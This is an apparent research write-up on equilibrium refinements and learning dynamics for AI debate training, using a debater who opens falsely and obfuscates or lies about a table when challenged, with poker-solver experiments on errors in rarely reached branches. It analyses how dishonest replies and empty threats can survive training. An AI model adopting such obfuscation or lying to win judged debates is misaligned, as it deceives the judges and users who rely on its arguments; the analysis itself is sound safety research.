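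Selten argued in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that subgame perfection does not remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game. For example, if Bob's reasoning is private and Alice cannot tell whether he has found a real error, her reply does not begin a subgame, so subgame perfection may not constrain it.

Selten's solution was to suppose that players make mistakes. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) formalizes this using *perturbed games*, in which every move has a positive minimum probability and players choose freely subject to these minimums. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a limit of Nash equilibria of such games as all the minimums shrink to zero. It only has to be the limit for one sequence of minimums, so an equilibrium can depend on which mistakes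 are relatively common.

Suppose Bob must challenge at least 1% of false openings. If Alice plans to obfuscate every time, she loses 0.247 relative to the soft-optimal reply whenever he challenges, or about 0.0025 per false opening. Even this small loss rules the plan out in an exact equilibrium. At a tremble of one in a million, the loss is a ten-thousandth as large, but her best reply is still to obfuscate 29% of the time, because the reach probability cancels. Bob therefore prefers to challenge, and Alice to open honestly, as often as the trembles allow. As the trembles shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches one in which Alice always opens honestly, Bob would always challenge a false opening, and Alice would obfuscate in 29% of her replies to a challenge.

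In Selten's definition, every player trembles, and each player takes into account the mistakes it may itself make later. To express this, Selten introduced the *agent normal form*, which assigns each information set to a separate agent with the same payoffs as the player it belongs to. When Alice chooses the opening, she therefore treats her later reply as the choice of another agent, who might make a mistake.

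### Sequential equilibrium and beliefs

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game. To choose optimally at an information set with several histories, a player needs to know how likely each history is. A *sequential equilibrium* therefore consists of a policy for each player and a *belief*, or probability distribution over histories, at each information set.

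Bayes' rule determines the belief at any information set that play reaches with positive probability. At the other information sets, applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* how the definition supplies the missing beliefs. One takes policies that give every move some probability, calculates beliefs from them by Bayes' rule, and lets the policies approach the equilibrium. The limits of those beliefs are called *consistent*.

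In the three-move debate, each information set contains one history, so only one belief is possible at each. Obfuscating with certainty is not sequentially rational because it is not optimal for the remainder of the debate.

Suppose that in half of all debates Bob has a document that exposes the flaw, and that he words his challenge the same way with or without it. Obfuscation wins with probability 0.65 if he has the document and 0.75 if he does not. If Alice plans always to obfuscate, she still deters him in both cases. He then never challenges, so Bayes' rule does not determine what Alice should believe if he does. Trembles can support any belief. If mistaken challenges are much more common when Bob lacks the document, the limiting belief is that he lacks it, and vice versa. Alice's best reply ranges from 24% to 34% obfuscation, depending on her belief. Bob would challenge at either rate,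 so no belief makes the threat credible. In other games, the choice of belief can determine whether a challenge is worthwhile.

Sequential equilibrium uses the trembles only to form beliefs, whereas Selten's definition requires a policy to be optimal while the trembles are still present. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) gives an equivalent description, due to Kreps and Wilson. Both concepts take limits of optimal play in games with trembles, but for sequential equilibrium the payoffs may also shift slightly along the way. When two moves tie, such a shift can break the tie in either direction. Sequential equilibrium can therefore retain a move that Selten's condition rejects because it would do worse if an opponent made a mistake.

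### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

van Damme (1984), in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria*, introduced a concept that differs from Selten's in whose mistakes a player considers. In a *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, each player allows for the others' trembles but assumes that it will carry out its own later moves as planned.

The formal definition begins with policies that give every move positive probability. For each move available at an information set, the player finds the best continuation that begins with that move, against opponents who tremble. If a move's best continuation is worse than another's, the player may use that move with probability at most ε. Quasi-perfect equilibria are the limits of such policies as ε goes to zero.

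Under the definition, Bob may tremble into a challenge, and Alice's best reply is again to obfuscate 29% of the time. When she chooses her opening, she compares 0.5 with the 0.165 that her best continuation yields after a challenge. A small slip in her own reply would not reverse a gap this large, so the quasi-perfect and trembling-hand results agree.

Quasi-perfect equilibrium and Selten's definition can differ when moves tie. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives a one-player example. The player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue to a second decision, where one move gives 1 and the other gives 0. A quasi-perfect player may continue, because it is certain it will choose correctly. Selten's definition rules out continuing, because any chance of a slip makes the immediate payoff better.

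Another of their examples shows a flaw in Selten's definition. Two players with identical payoffs can each complete a task. The first could guarantee the good outcome by acting herself, but the definition allows her to hand the task to the second because she thinks he is less likely to slip. Blume and Meier propose a concept in which each player treats their own slips as possible but infinitely less likely than everyone else's. This concept still does not produce a subset of Selten's equilibria, because in one of their games the trembling-hand and quasi-perfect equilibria have no policy profile in common.

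These disagreements are rare. Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential. Pimienta and Shen use an earlier theorem by Blume and Zame to prove that the three sets of equilibria coincide except when the payoffs lie in a closed set of lower dimension than the set of all possible payoffs. Payoffs chosen at random would almost never lie in that set, but a debate's payoffs could if several lines of argument are certain to win and therefore tie.

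The theorem also assumes fixed payoffs at the ends of a finite tree. A KL penalty depends on Alice's move probabilities as well as her moves, so the theorem does not automatically apply. In the three-move debate, one can check the best replies directly.

### Soft choices at each decision

Another way to give every move some probability is to make choices noisy, with better moves more likely than worse ones. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) introduced the agent quantal response equilibrium, which applies this idea separately at every information set. Its *logit* version uses the soft-optimal formula with equal reference probabilities for all moves. McKelvey and Palfrey developed it to describe how people play, and found that it predicted patterns in several laboratory games.

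They call the condition a statistical version of sequential rationality. Alice's choice of reply depends on what she would win with each reply once Bob has challenged, however seldom he does. Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, states that the limit of any convergent sequence of agent quantal response equilibria, as the noise disappears, is a sequential equilibrium.

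That limit is an equilibrium of the original, unpenalized game. Suppose both players make soft choices at all three decisions, with a reference probability of 0.5 for each opening and each of Bob's moves, and 0.02 for obfuscation. As β falls, the equilibrium changes as follows.

| β | Alice obfuscates if challenged | Bob challenges a false opening | Alice opens falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 84% | 30% |
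| 0.1 | 89% | 41% | 76% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 12% | 90% |

In the limit as β goes to zero, Alice always opens falsely and Bob always concedes. This is a proper sequential equilibrium, because without a penalty Alice really would obfuscate. The limit makes the choices exact but also removes the incentive to stay near the honest reference.

McKelvey and Palfrey also note that their predictions can change when the game tree is redrawn in a way that should not matter. Suppose an honest reply and two styles of obfuscation all win equally often. A single soft choice with equal reference probabilities gives each reply one third. If Alice first chooses whether to obfuscate and then chooses a style, with equal reference probabilities at each step, the honest reply gets one half. A reference policy avoids this particular problem if its probabilities for the two steps multiply to those for the single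 step. When the styles win at different rates, the two trees generally agree only if the value used at the first step also includes the KL penalty from the second.

### Soft choices among complete plans

Ling and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, an own-reach entropy bonus produces the play of a *quantal response equilibrium of the reduced normal form*. (Entropy measures how random a choice is.) In this equilibrium, each player makes one noisy choice among complete plans before the game begins. Plans in the reduced form omit decisions that their own earlier moves rule out, so Alice has three: open honestly; open falsely and reply honestly if challenged; or open falsely and obfuscate if challenged.

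The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. Suppose one of Alice's moves can lead to two later information sets, depending on what Bob does. Ling and colleagues replace her two choices with a single choice among pairs of replies, one for each information set. For given probabilities at each information set, a distribution over pairs has the highest entropy when the two replies are independent, and its entropy is then the sum of the two local entropies. The bonus for choosing a pair is therefore the sum of the two local bonuses. Both bonuses count in full, although Bob's move will lead to only one of the information sets, and the probability of Alice's earlier move multiplies their sum. Repeating this step turns the whole tree into a list of plans without changing the probabilities of play.

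This equivalence greatly reduces computation. Ling and colleagues describe a one-card poker game with n cards in which each player has 2^(2n) plans, but the own-reach formulation needs only about 4n numbers. For 13 cards, that is about 67 million plans compared with 52 numbers.

Ling and colleagues point out that their solution differs slightly from McKelvey and Palfrey's. The difference matters in rare branches because only the choice among plans includes others' reach as a factor. With the same references as before and β at 0.2, Alice obfuscates after 12% of challenges instead of 29%. She makes a false opening 27% of the time, and Bob challenges 64% of these.

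The limits differ too. Under the choice among plans with β = 0.01, Alice opens falsely in over 99.9% of debates, Bob challenges about 10% of the time, and Alice obfuscates in 87% of her replies. As β goes to zero, her rate of obfuscation approaches 5/6, the rate that makes Bob indifferent between conceding and challenging. Without a penalty, her best reply is to obfuscate every time. But Bob's challenges become rare as quickly as Alice's choices become more sensitive to payoffs, so her incentive never becomes strong enough to make her always obfuscate. The limit is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential one.

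An own-reach penalty thus applies to a threat that Alice never carries out, and it leaves her less reason to choose well after a rare challenge.

### A reference policy that supplies its own trembles

KL penalties can keep every move in use without the assumption that players make mistakes. If both players face KL penalties at every decision and each reference gives every move a positive probability, then, as in the derivation, neither player reduces a move's probability to zero at an information set that play reaches.

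The first decision is always reached, so every opening has positive probability. Every decision that follows an opening then has positive reach, and the same argument applies down to the end of the tree, so no information set is off-path. In an exact equilibrium with full-reach penalties, each player must therefore choose optimally at every information set, given the penalties still to come.

This removes Alice's threat even if her opening is still unpenalized. Suppose Bob is now penalized for departing from his reference policy, with a β of 0.2, and that the reference challenges half of all false openings. If he is certain that Alice will obfuscate, he still challenges 38% of the time. Alice would be penalized for her plan in all of those debates, so her best reply is again the soft-optimal one.

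A reference that seldom challenges gives much weaker protection. If Bob's reference challenges only 1% of false openings, neither the threat nor the honest opening survives in an exact equilibrium. Bob expects 29% obfuscation and would win far more often by challenging, but the penalty keeps him near his reference, so he challenges only 4.9% of the time. A false opening is then worth 0.579 to Alice after her own penalty. For her to prefer honesty, Bob's reference has to challenge at least 5.5% of false openings. The designer therefore has to give a move positive probability and also leave the opponent free to use it when it works.

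The threat can still be part of an approximate equilibrium. With the 1% reference, Bob challenges 0.6% of false openings when he expects Alice to obfuscate with certainty. If she holds to that plan, she loses 0.247 in each challenged debate but only 0.0015 on average, and no player can gain more than 0.0015 by changing policy. If the reference challenged one false opening in a billion, this maximum gain would fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both cases are instances of the ε/reach bound from the derivation. A language model may well assign some probability to every reply, but training would almost never sample trembles as rare as one in a billion.

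### Dishonest replies that survive every refinement

All of these refinements test only whether Alice would carry out her plan, not whether the plan is honest. Even in the trembling-hand equilibrium with β at 0.2, she obfuscates 29% of the time after a challenge, compared with 2% under the reference, because obfuscation often wins.

With a smaller β, the threat becomes credible. At β = 0.1, Alice's soft-optimal reply is to obfuscate 89% of the time, and she wins 63.5% of the challenged debates. Bob does better to concede, so Alice opens falsely in every debate. This outcome satisfies trembling-hand perfection, sequential equilibrium and quasi-perfection. The measured divergence is exactly zero, because the only decision that carries a penalty is never reached.

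The value of β at which Alice stops opening falsely depends on which players are penalized and on how the designer weights the penalty. In this table, Bob has no penalty of his own.

| Penalty on Alice's reply | β above which she opens honestly |
|---|---|
| Full-reach, charged to Alice alone, any Nash equilibrium allowed | No finite β guarantees it |
| Full-reach, charged to Alice alone, with vanishing trembles | 0.109 |
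| Full-reach, credited to Bob | 0.051 |
| Own-reach | 0.036 |

The own-reach penalty needs the smallest β because Alice incurs the full penalty for the deterrent in advance. Crediting Bob also works at a fairly small β, since he then gains from making her use a heavily penalized reply. Below these values, a false opening is profitable under all four arrangements.

Changing the judge can have the same effect as changing β. If obfuscation won every time instead of 70% of the time, Alice would use it after 65% of challenges even at a β of 0.2. She would win 68% of the challenged debates, and Bob would again concede. If obfuscation won less than 60% of the time, Bob would not be deterred even if Alice always obfuscated, and the false opening would fail without a refinement.

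## Learning theory: weak correction where play seldom goes

Equilibrium theory does not explain how a debater that starts from another policy would reach an equilibrium, or how long that would take. Reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments to a policy, and those adjustments are weak in branches that are rarely reached.

### The update at one information set

The simplest learner to analyse is a *tabular* one, which stores separate numbers for each information set. When Bob challenges the table of results, Alice lies with probability x, and the learner stores the log-odds, θ = ln(x/(1 − x)). A *policy gradient* method changes θ in proportion to the slope of the training objective.

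Under the full-reach penalty, the part of the objective that depends on θ is the reach probability r times Alice's expected payoff minus β × KL in the branch. A small increase in θ raises x at the rate x(1 − x). A small increase in x gains her the difference in winning chances, 0.4, and adds β(θ − θ_ρ) to her penalty, where θ_ρ = −4.6 is the log-odds of lying under the reference. The slope is therefore

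r × x(1 − x) × [ 0.4 − β(θ − θ_ρ) ].

For any reach probability r, the bracket is zero at the soft-optimal policy, where she lies 35.5% of the time when β = 0.1. But r multiplies both the reward term and the penalty term, so each step towards that policy shrinks in proportion to r. A correction that takes T updates in a branch that every debate enters therefore takes T/r updates in a branch reached with probability r. The same holds at earlier decisions if Q includes later payoffs and penalties.

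Suppose Alice has come to lie 90% of the time in this branch. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, she needs the following number of updates to bring the rate down to 50%.

| Reach probability | Updates needed | Expected visits in 100,000 debates | Chance of no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | 100 | Practically 0 |
| 0.00001 | 8.2 million | 1 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 82 million | 0.1 | 90% |

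Under an own-reach penalty, the penalty term keeps its full strength if Bob is the one who makes the branch rare, and the rate falls from 90% to 50% in about 23 updates however seldom he makes the challenge. (That assumes exact gradients. A learner that only samples debates has to visit the branch first.)

The factor x(1 − x) causes a separate delay. If Alice lies 99.9% of the time, the factor is only about 0.001, so an entrenched habit changes slowly even in a common branch. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that such methods can need exponentially many steps in long decision problems, even with exact gradients and starting states that make exploration easy. The theorem covers training without a penalty, and they take it as a hint that some regularization may be necessary.

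### Branches that training never visits

The last two columns of the table concern sampling. If each debate has a 0.00001 probability of reaching a branch, the probability that 100,000 independent debates all miss it is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%.

The learner gains little information from one visit. It can compute the log-ratio for Alice's reply exactly, but the judge's verdict is a single win or loss. If Alice lies 99% of the time, it takes 100 visits on average for her to try the honest reply once, which at this reach means ten million debates. Dividing each update by the reach probability would make the update from each visit larger, but it would not make visits more frequent.

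A tabular learner that starts from the honest reference policy keeps that policy in any branch it never visits. Slow correction is therefore dangerous only when something else moves Alice towards lying at a rate that does not depend on reach.

### Drift in the ultimatum game

Economists studied such a force in the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that the responder will accept any positive offer and the proposer will offer as little as possible, but in laboratory experiments proposers often offer half. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) asked whether trial-and-error learning leads to the subgame-perfect outcome.

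In their smaller version of the game, the proposer makes either a high offer or a low one. A high offer gives both players 2. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. The proposer's position resembles Bob's in the three-move debate, because refusal deters low offers in the same way that obfuscation deters challenges.

Let x now be the fraction of proposers who offer high and y the fraction of responders who would accept a low offer. Under the *replicator equation*, a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average payoff:

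dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The factor 1 − x in the second line is the probability of a low offer, which is the reach probability of the responder's decision. The pressure to accept low offers therefore disappears as the offers do. If fewer than two thirds of responders would accept a low offer, proposers do better to offer high, and the population can settle with many responders still willing to refuse low offers.

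Gale and colleagues didn't think this was enough reason to doubt subgame perfection, because rare low offers might restore the pressure. They therefore added noise by assuming that some agents misread the situation and learn a strategy suited to another game, which pulls each population towards an even mix of its two strategies. This adds δ₁(½ − x) to the first equation and δ₂(½ − y) to the second, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the noise levels of proposers and responders. These terms are called *drift*, and the responders' drift has no factor of 1 − x.

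The proposers' noise maintains a small share of low offers proportional to δ₁, so the pressure to accept them is also proportional to δ₁. The opposing drift is proportional to δ₂. When both are small, only the ratio δ₂/δ₁ matters. Gale and colleagues proved that if this ratio is below 3 + 2√2, about 5.8, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is the only stable outcome as the noise vanishes. Above that threshold, a second stable outcome exists in which nearly all proposers make high offers.

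For example, when δ₁ is 0.0001 and δ₂ is 0.001, about 47% of responders in the second outcome are ready to refuse a low offer, and proposers make one only about 0.012% of the time. A responder who refuses gives up the whole payoff of 1, yet this pattern can continue indefinitely.

Gale and colleagues assume that agents make more learning errors when less is at stake. This would make responders noisier, because a responder who seldom gets a low offer has very little at stake. The researchers simulated a full game with 40 units to divide, starting from an even spread of strategies, and made the noise depend on the stakes. Proposers settled on an offer of 9 in all 16 settings of the noise parameters. This is a numerical result, and the researchers warn against attaching importance to the number 9.

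Even when learning reaches the subgame-perfect outcome, it may take a long time. In simulations with fixed noise, proposers first settled on offers of 7 or 9 at every noise level, and at some levels they later moved down to offers as low as 1. At those levels, a designer who stopped training at the first plateau would have seen the wrong equilibrium.

The direction of drift matters as much as its strength. If the proposer got 5 instead of 3 from an accepted low offer, an even split of responders between accepting and refusing would no longer deter low offers, and the second outcome would vanish unless the noise favoured refusal. Similarly, in the three-move debate, Alice has to obfuscate at least 5/6 of the time to deter Bob. Drift towards an even split wouldn't sustain her threat, so she would need drift that favours obfuscation.

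The argument also holds only if selection weakens smoothly as payoff differences shrink. It fails for learners who switch at once to the best reply, however small its advantage. Gale and colleagues argue that nearly any smooth rule would work, and *A Model of Evolutionary Drift* reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of payoff-based rules with a different model of noise.

Suppose that at every update, again with a step size of 1, some outside influence adds 0.0001 to Alice's log-odds of lying in her reply about the table. If every debate reaches the branch, her lying rate hardly changes from 35.5%. At a reach of 0.01, it settles at about 45%. Below a reach of about 0.003, the reward and penalty together are too weak to balance the drift, and her lying rate rises towards 100%. A summed unweighted penalty would keep it at about 1.1% in the same rare branch, because its pull towards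 the reference doesn't weaken with reach.

### Mistaken beliefs that nobody tests

Drift changes what Alice would do in the rare branch. A bad outcome can also persist because Bob is wrong about what she would do.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's policy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs must be correct along the path of play but can be wrong elsewhere. In the three-move debate with β at 0.2, suppose Bob concedes because he believes that Alice would always obfuscate after a challenge. She would obfuscate only 29% of the time, so he would do better to challenge. Because he never challenges, he never learns this, and Alice continues to open falsely.

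Alice's own reply is soft-optimal here, so a designer who examined only her policy in the rare branch would not find the threat. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) cites a proof that the visible outcomes match those of Nash equilibria when there are two players, each holds one consistent belief, and the chance moves are known. The mistaken belief supports the same course of play as the empty threat did.

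A debater trained by policy gradients may have no explicit beliefs, but its estimate of how well a move will do can be affected similarly. Fudenberg and Levine note that learners who track only the rewards of their actions can behave in much the same way.

Experimentation can correct false beliefs about unusual moves, but only to a limited depth. According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players who learn rationally will try enough unusual moves to discover what happens one step off the path. Their opponents then have to respond, and have a reason to respond well, which would be enough to expose Alice's real reply. False beliefs about play two or more steps off the path can survive even among very patient players, because experimenting at a decision that seldom arises has little value. In a long debate, an unusual objection to an unusual reply could remain untested. Ordinary policy-gradient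 training doesn't select moves for the information they would provide, so it tries informative moves only when its current policy happens to sample them.

Bob could also work out Alice's reply by reasoning. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of the concept in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict replies off the path. This leads to the subgame-perfect outcome in two-stage games with no hidden moves, but not generally in longer ones. To reason this way, a debater would need to know Alice's penalty as well as her chance of winning.

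### When evolution does find the right reply

*Backward induction* finds the best move at each final decision, then works back up the tree to the first. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) proves that, in its model, selection and rare mutation lead most individuals to play the backward-induction move most of the time, including at decisions that play seldom reaches. This result seems to contradict the ultimatum-game analysis.

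The theorem applies to finite games with no hidden moves and a single backward-induction equilibrium. Each decision has its own population, whose members are each programmed with one move. In every period, one randomly chosen member of each population may mutate to a random move or switch by selection to one that does strictly better against the current populations. Mutation must be rare and the populations large, and the product of mutation rate and population size must stay above some positive constant. Gorodeisky later showed in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* (2006) that this lower bound is unnecessary.

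Suppose the population at Bob's decision has a million members and one of them mutates into a challenger. The mutant keeps that move for at least a million periods on average, because only one member can change per period. Throughout that time Alice's reply has some effect on payoffs, so selection acts on the population that controls it. The mutants along a path therefore don't have to appear at the same moment, since an early one can still be present when another arises elsewhere and play reaches the deeper decision.

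Unlike in Gale and colleagues' model, selection in Hart's model depends on which move is better, not on how much better it is. With one challenger in a million, Alice's better reply gains only a millionth as much as it would if everyone challenged, but it spreads at the same rate. Hart's model therefore lacks the reach factor that slows correction under the replicator equation and policy gradients. Hart names the replicator as a case for further study, and notes that large populations might weaken selection if the size of the payoff difference mattered.

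The two results also concern behavior over different lengths of time. Gale and colleagues themselves expect chance events to lead to the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, but they think this would take too long to matter for experiments.

Hart's theorem gives limited reassurance for debate training. A tabular policy gradient weights corrections by reach, as the replicator does, and Bob's private reasoning is hidden from Alice. Hart conjectures, but does not prove, that every evolutionarily stable equilibrium is still subgame perfect when there is hidden information.

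### One network for every branch

Hart assumes that a separate "gene" controls each decision, but in a neural network the same parameters determine Alice's replies throughout the tree. An update from one debate can therefore change what she would say in a branch that no debate has entered.

For a small update, the change in her log-odds of lying in a rare branch is roughly proportional to

r × (push from the rare branch) + c × R × (push from a common branch),

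where R is the reach of the common branch. The number c measures how strongly an update for one branch carries over to the other. It is 0 for a tabular learner and 1 if the network treats the two situations alike, and it can be negative. With r at 0.001, R at 1 and pushes of equal size in opposite directions, the common branch determines the direction of change whenever c exceeds 0.001.

The second term is a form of drift, since it does not contain r. It resembles the noise in the ultimatum game, which also came from habits suited to other situations. If long technical passages win common debates, Alice may learn to obfuscate in the rare branch, although she has never been rewarded for it there. She may also check the sums in the rare branch, even where a lie would have won, if checking them wins common debates. A β that keeps her close to the honest reference in common branches can also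 restrain her in the rare branch, because both depend on the same parameters.

This source of drift fades as the common branches approach their optimum. If the network can tell the situations apart, the rare branch's weak gradient can then correct the habit inherited from the common branches, towards honesty or lying. But with a reach of 0.001, this correction is about a thousand times slower than learning in the common branches, and training may end long before it finishes. If Bob keeps changing his policy, the common branches may never settle.

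The formula follows from a first-order approximation and holds for small updates. The size and sign of c depend on the network and on how similarly it represents the situations, so nobody can derive them from the game tree alone. It is therefore only a conjecture that a trained debater's rare replies will mostly resemble its common ones.

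## Computed solutions of small games: errors measured branch by branch

Slow correction in rare branches would do little harm if the errors left there were small. The ε/r bound from the derivation only limits how large those errors can be. Measuring their actual size requires checking every branch, which is impossible in a natural-language debate but easy in a small poker game. A computer can go through every information set and calculate how much the player loses by following its policy once play has reached that point.

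### Exploitability and regret conditional on reach

The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is *exploitability*. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that, for zero-sum games, amounts to the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's current policy. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If Alice makes an error in a rare branch, exploitability counts her loss there only in proportion to reach, as in the derivation.

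Bob may profit from Alice's error by entering the branch more often, and exploitability includes that gain too. But suppose entering the branch is already a mistake that gives Alice 5 chips if she replies well. If she replies carelessly and returns all 5, Bob still has no reason to enter, so the exploitability can be zero. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) gives a small zero-sum game in which an equilibrium reply gives up a payoff of 5 in this way. This can happen because a Nash equilibrium guarantees a player only the value of the game, not the extra payoff available after an opponent's mistake.

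*Regret conditional on reach* measures what Alice loses after such a mistake. The calculation assumes that play reaches the information set with probability one and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each history in it. The regret is how much Alice's expected payoff would rise if she switched to a best response there and at all her later information sets. In the example it is 5 chips, however rarely Bob blunders.

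### Forced moves in Leduc poker

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, tested whether small forced trembles reduce these errors. They used Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with two copies of each card. Each player pays one chip into the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card and the players bet again. If nobody folds, a player whose card matches the shared card wins. If neither card matches, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. The standard deck has six cards, and Farina and colleagues also used a ten-card deck.

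They compared their method with two standard solvers. The first, CFR+, is a version of *counterfactual regret minimization*. At each information set, it keeps a running total for every move of how much better the player would have done with that move than with its actual play. It resets negative totals to zero and plays moves in proportion to their totals. The second, the *excessive gap technique* (EGT), calculates smoothed best responses for both players and gradually reduces the smoothing. Both approach a Nash equilibrium, but neither guarantees low regret in rarely reached branches.

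Farina and colleagues modified CFR+ so that it plays every move with probability at least ξ. At an information set with n moves, each move receives ξ and the solver distributes the remaining 1 − nξ as usual. With three moves and ξ = 0.01, that remainder is 97%. They proved that the modified solver approaches an equilibrium of the perturbed game and that its average regret after T iterations is at most a constant divided by √T, the same worst-case guarantee as ordinary counterfactual regret minimization.

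They then found the largest conditional regret at any information set. The table shows roughly how many times larger this regret was without forced moves than in the better runs with them.

| Solver without forced moves | Six-card Leduc | Ten-card Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | More than 10 times | About 100 times |
| EGT | About 100 times | About 100 times |

These errors were also large in absolute terms, according to Farina and colleagues, who give 23 as the largest possible regret at an information set in either game. Kroer and colleagues give 22 for the ten-card game. Neither paper explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the ratios in the table.

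The result depends on ξ. The middle column below assumes three moves, of which the player would like to make only one.

| ξ | Probability forced onto the other two moves | Result in both games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | Regret stays relatively high |
| 0.05 | 10% | Regret stays relatively high |
| 0.01 | 2% | Low regret, reasonably quickly |
| 0.005 | 1% | Low regret, reasonably quickly |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | Very slow where reach is low |

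Farina and colleagues therefore favour values of ξ between 0.005 and 0.01. Large values fail because the forced moves are errors. If a forced move loses 5 chips, the player loses on average 0.5 chips each time the decision arises with a ξ of 0.1, but 0.025 with a ξ of 0.005.

Forced moves make the strategy noticeably more exploitable only late in a run. At first, total regret in the original game falls almost as fast with forced moves as without them. Once the solver has nearly solved the perturbed game, this regret stops falling, while ordinary CFR+ continues to improve. Farina and colleagues describe the trade-off in words and plots but don't give numerical values for it.

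Kroer and colleagues built the same minimum probabilities into EGT. They shifted and rescaled its smoothing function to apply to the probability left over after every move has received ξ. In ten-card Leduc they again found a gap of two orders of magnitude, and the same range of ξ worked best. Two very different solvers improved in the same way, so the forced moves are probably responsible. But the same three researchers wrote both papers and used the same poker game, so the second result is not an independent replication.

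### How early errors survive

The way CFR+ works suggests one reason for the errors. It multiplies each addition to its totals by the others' reach. If that reach never changed, it would cancel, because only the proportions between the totals matter. (A policy gradient lacks this cancellation, since the size of each step matters.)

In practice the reach changes as the opponent learns, because early in a run the opponent still enters many branches that it later abandons. Suppose the others' reach is 0.5 in one early iteration and 0.001 in each later one. The early iteration then counts as much as 500 later ones, although it reflects play against a much weaker opponent. If the opponent stops entering the branch, the totals there stop changing. Keeping the later reach at 0.01 would reduce the 500 to 50, which may be why solvers made faster progress in rare branches with larger values of ξ.

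A player's own reach matters too. The theory guarantees that the average policy over all iterations approaches equilibrium, but not that the latest policy does. In the averaging formula that Masaka and colleagues give, each iteration's weight at an information set is proportional to the player's own reach in that iteration. If Alice enters a branch often in early iterations and avoids it later, her early replies dominate the average there, even if her latest replies are good.

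### Weak replies and dishonest replies

In these experiments, a solver came close to equilibrium but still left large errors in rare branches. The derivation had shown only that this was possible. The maximum error doesn't measure how many information sets have large errors, since one very bad reply could produce it.

The comparison suggests that a debater's good overall win rate is poor evidence that it replies well in lines of argument that a strong opponent avoids. A user who opens one of these lines out of curiosity may get a much weaker reply than the win rate would lead them to expect.

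A weak reply can be honest, though. In the trial example, the lie about the table wins more often than the honest reply, so always replying honestly has a conditional regret of 0.4 and always lying has none. If a solver removed all conditional regret here, Alice would lie every time. If the payoff includes the KL penalty, regret measures the loss relative to the soft-optimal reply, which is also often dishonest.

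None of these solvers had an honest reference policy. Leduc has no equivalent of telling the truth, and a successful bluff is good play. The experiments therefore support the claim that ordinary solving neglects rare branches, but they give no reason to expect the resulting errors to favour lies.

The solvers also had an advantage over a debater in training, because they tried all the players' moves on every pass through the game tree. In large games a solver has to sample. Masaka and colleagues mostly sampled with a fixed random policy instead of the players' current ones, so that the solver could still visit branches the players had abandoned. The solver must then correct for the difference between the two policies, which can make its payoff estimates very noisy.

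### Why a penalty and forced moves do different jobs

A fixed ξ leaves a permanent error, so both 2017 papers proposed shrinking ξ during the run. *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) presents a method that does this. It combines forced moves with an own-reach penalty that pulls each player towards an even mix of moves, and gradually reduces both.

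The forced moves keep every branch in play. Without a penalty, however, a perturbed game can have several equilibria, and as ξ shrinks the set of equilibria can jump or split into branches. An algorithm that tries to follow one of them may lose it. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that it changes smoothly with the settings. (Masaka and colleagues use "perturbation" for a KL penalty towards an anchor policy, which does not impose a fixed minimum probability on any move.)

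The forced moves are necessary even though a penalty towards an even mix already gives every move some probability. Bernasconi and colleagues show this with a game in which both players choose once, at the same time. The second player pays the first the amount in the table.

| First player's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Centre | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

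Bottom is always worse than Centre, so the first player chooses it only by mistake. Left and Right differ only when this happens: Left then lowers the second player's payoff by 0.6 and Right lowers it by 0.2. In the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, the second player chooses Middle two thirds of the time and Right one third, and never chooses Left. With a fading penalty and no forced moves, the second player still chooses Left one sixth of the time in the limit, because the first player's mistakes disappear so quickly that the second player has almost no reason to prefer Right.

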